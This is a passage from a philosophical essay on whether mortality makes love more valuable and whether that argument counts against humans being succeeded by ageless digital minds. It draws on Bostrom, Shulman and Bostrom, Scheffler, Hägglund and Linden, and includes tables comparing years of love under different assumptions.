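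Humans might not keep their limits either. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines do all the necessary work and human nature is "fully malleable". Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, calls the danger there existentialist rather than existential, since people would survive but might struggle to find a point in living. A human couple in that world would be mortal only if they chose to be. It would then be a mistake to compare mortal humans with ageless digital minds, because humans and digital minds could each be mortal or ageless.

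A chosen limit would probably not deepen love in the way an unavoidable one might. A couple might decline backups to make their evenings together precious, but they could change their minds when one of them fell ill, and if they loved each other they probably would. To prevent this, someone would have to make the limit impossible to lift. A father who kept a vaccine from his daughter to make her friendships more intense would be wronging her, and a company that denied its minds backups for the same reason would seem to wrong them almost as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind with a short life and the potential for a long one may suffer a large deprivation, which could give it a strong claim to more time. Makers could build digital minds with human limits, but improving the minds' love would not be enough to justify doing so.

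The argument also divides possible successors by whether they are finite, rather than by whether they descend from us. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by independent AI still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks why "us" could not include AI systems too. These questions are central for an opponent who cares about descent, as in *Why I am not a successionist*, but they don't affect the argument from finitude.

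| Who comes after us | Does finitude count against it? | Does descent count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human descendants who age and die | No | No |
| Human descendants who do neither | Yes | No |
| Independent digital minds with human limits | No | Yes |
| Independent digital minds without those limits | Yes | Yes |

Someone who is horrified by the third row and untroubled by the second is not worried about finitude.

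### Whether a cure for ageing would be a loss

The second row raises a further problem. If a longer life makes love worse, a cure for ageing would be bad for love, and vaccines and clean water have already been bad for it to some extent. For most of history, parents could expect some of their children to die. Few people think that modern parents love their children less because those children are more likely to survive.

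A defender can answer this by saying that love requires only the certainty of dying eventually. Vaccines and even a cure for ageing would leave that certainty in place, because accidents would still kill everyone at some point. But nearly all digital minds would be mortal in this sense too. A mind with a constant one-in-a-million risk each year of being lost along with all its backups is as certain to die eventually as we are, so the third premise would be false of it. If the defender replies that a million years is much too long, then love requires a short life, which ageless humans would also lack. A limit in between, such as 300 years, would rule out most digital minds without counting against most medicine, but the defender would have to explain why love requires a life shorter than that.

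Some writers accept the conclusion. Linden, in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, cites the bioethicist Leon Kass, who considers death a blessing for everyone, including people who don't realise it. Kass would therefore not be troubled that his view makes a cure for ageing look bad. Daniel Callahan, another bioethicist, thought that people could live a full life by 65 and that a death after 80 was sad but not tragic.

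Many other people seem content with a short life. The writer David Ewing Duncan asked 30,000 people at his talks how long they would like to live, and let them imagine medical breakthroughs. According to Linden, about 60% chose 80 years, 30% chose 120, nearly 10% chose 150, and fewer than 1% chose to live for ever. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, the average ideal lifespan was about 90 years. These answers are close to the lifespans people already expect, which suggests that people base their ideal on what is normal. They also don't show that anyone wants to die at 80 for the sake of love. Someone who expects to be lonely and in pain after 80 may choose that age for that reason alone, even when invited to imagine better medicine.

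The objection is not decisive, because a cure for ageing could take something from love and still be well worth having. Anaesthetics deprived surgical patients of a chance to show courage, but we are right to use them. If we would accept a small loss to love in exchange for ending ageing, we should ask whether we would accept the same loss if digital minds replaced humans.

### Fifty years against five hundred

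Death deprives lovers of all the years they would otherwise have had. Any benefit of mortality has to make up for this loss.

If the value of love adds up over time, and finitude makes each year of love m times better, then a 50-year bond is worth 50m and a 500-year bond without finitude is worth 500. The shorter bond is worth more only if m is greater than 10. If m were 10, a year of the longer bond would be worth about five weeks of the shorter one. People who say a deadline makes love sweeter seldom mean it makes love ten times better, and no study has measured m.

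This compares one couple with another, but replacement involves whole populations, in which new people can take the place of those who die. If a town has room for a single couple, it can have ten marriages of 50 years in succession or one of 500. Both add up to 500 years of love, so the short marriages are worth more in total if m is above 1. But they also produce ten bereavements instead of one. If each bereavement is as bad for the survivor as five years of the longer love are good, the ten marriages are worth 500m − 50 and the long one is worth 495, so m has to exceed 1.09. That is a much easier standard to meet, and it is the best case for the argument from finitude.

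It assumes that a digital mind takes up as much room as a person. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to need far fewer resources. To illustrate, they suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that sustains one human for a year could sustain 120 digital minds for the same time.

| What both sides have in common | Years of love with finitude | Years of love without it | m must exceed |
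|---|---|---|---|
| One couple each | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| Room for one couple over 500 years | 500, in ten marriages | 500, in one marriage | 1, or 1.09 with the cost of grief |
| The same energy, at Shulman and Bostrom's rate | 1 | 120 | 120 |

The last row assumes that humans and digital minds spend the same share of their lives in love. Running digital minds faster would not change that row much, since a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the hardware.

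Many people would reject the assumption that love adds up like this. They might think later years count for less. If each year of a marriage were worth 2% less than the year before, 500 years would be worth only about 1.6 times as much as 50, so m would only have to exceed 1.6. Others might think later years count for more, because old couples know each other so well. If the tenth year were worth ten times the first, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, m would have to exceed 98.

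Scheffler could object that a marriage, like a novel, has a beginning, a middle and an end, and that its value lies partly in the whole, so making it ten times as long would not make it ten times as good. This objection has some force against the first row, but a marriage of 500 years also has a beginning and an end, and could have more stages in between.

Others would not add up the love of different people. In a slogan quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Jan Narveson says that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, the love that future minds would feel gives us no reason to create them, however much of it there would be. The same is true of future humans, so the view doesn't favour humans over digital minds.

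Counting years affects Hägglund's position the least. He thinks a deathless life would contain nothing to care about, so its years would add no value, however many there were. But he wants people to live longer, and a 500-year bond that ends in death is still finite, so he has no reason to prefer a 50-year bond.

### Whether praise of mortality is only consolation

Linden thinks that people praise death largely because they have had to put up with it. He calls this praise the "Wise View" because so many sages have taught it, and he traces it from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* to *Star Wars*. Gilgamesh learns that the gods kept eternal life for themselves. In the interview *Patrick Linden's Case Against Death*, Linden says that people have come up with "all kinds of tricks" to defend not minding death. He at first assumed that his students were only pretending to accept death to comfort each other,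 but later decided that they meant it.

In a footnote to *Deep Utopia*, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), Bostrom makes a related complaint about nature. He imagines an advanced civilization coming to Earth and insisting on preserving the ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including predators such as psychopaths. This looks like an absurd reason to leave people in danger. A visitor who refused to cure ageing because human love was so beautiful in its natural state would be making the same mistake.

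The charge is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't show that anyone's argument is wrong. A prisoner who tells himself that prison has taught him patience may be consoling himself, and he may also have become patient. Scheffler gives reasons for thinking that scarce time makes people set priorities, and his motives for accepting those reasons don't affect how good they are. The charge does weaken the argument from authority. If philosophers would have praised death whether or not it was good for us, their praise is hardly evidence that it is.

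Some of Linden's own examples are awkward for the claim that accepting death goes with loving well. In *Star Wars*, Darth Vader turns to evil partly because he cannot accept that the woman he loves might die in childbirth. Yoda, the wise old teacher who does accept death, advises people not to mourn or miss the dead, because attachment leads to jealousy. Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, fits the claim better, since he fears death above everything and cannot love.

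Supporters of replacement may also be consoling themselves. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Dying parents might say that they will live on in their children. One researcher at a major AI company made a similar claim to Vox's reporter, with less reason, saying that it would be fine if humans did not survive because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

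One way to test whether the idea that mortality deepens love is only a consolation is to imagine that people had always lived for 1,000 years and were offered 80-year lives in which love would be more urgent. I doubt that many would accept. Their refusal would not show which lifespan is better for love, since they might be as attached to what they were used to as we are. But if both populations would prefer to stay as they are, our contentment with 80 years is no evidence that it is the better length for love.

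### What happier minds might lack

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. On some theories of wellbeing, such a being need not love anyone. If pleasure is all that matters, engineers could build minds that felt it constantly. If satisfying desires is all that matters, they could build minds whose only desire was for somebody to press a certain red button once.

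Given the first premise, the problem with a future that contained only these minds is that they would have no friends. If friendship is good in itself, no amount of pleasure or button-pressing would replace it. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it does not depend on finitude.

The objection is weaker against minds that do have friends. But two minds could have everything that Shulman and Bostrom count as part of friendship without either being moved by the other's pain. Engineers might leave out the capacity to be moved in this way to spare the minds the suffering that evolution gave us. The minds would then lack the relational good of company in grief, even if they lived for only 80 years.

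Digital minds might be able to avoid most suffering and still keep some sympathy. Shulman and Bostrom mention David Pearce's proposal that minds could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range from agony to delight. If your friend's mood was usually 95 out of 100 and fell to 60 when she heard that your son had died, she would be responding to your loss, and she might cancel her plans to come and see you. But if 60 was still happier than you had been on your wedding day, you might not feel that she had understood. This would be less of a problem for two friends who both lived this way, since neither would ever be in agony and need the other to share it.

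People may not have to choose between human love and digital love. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary humans, it could be over 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If love in a short life has a value that no other love has, the third policy would also leave room for it. With that much wealth, though, many of the remaining humans would probably pay to stop ageing, leaving short lives to people who, like most of Duncan's audiences, think 80 years is enough.
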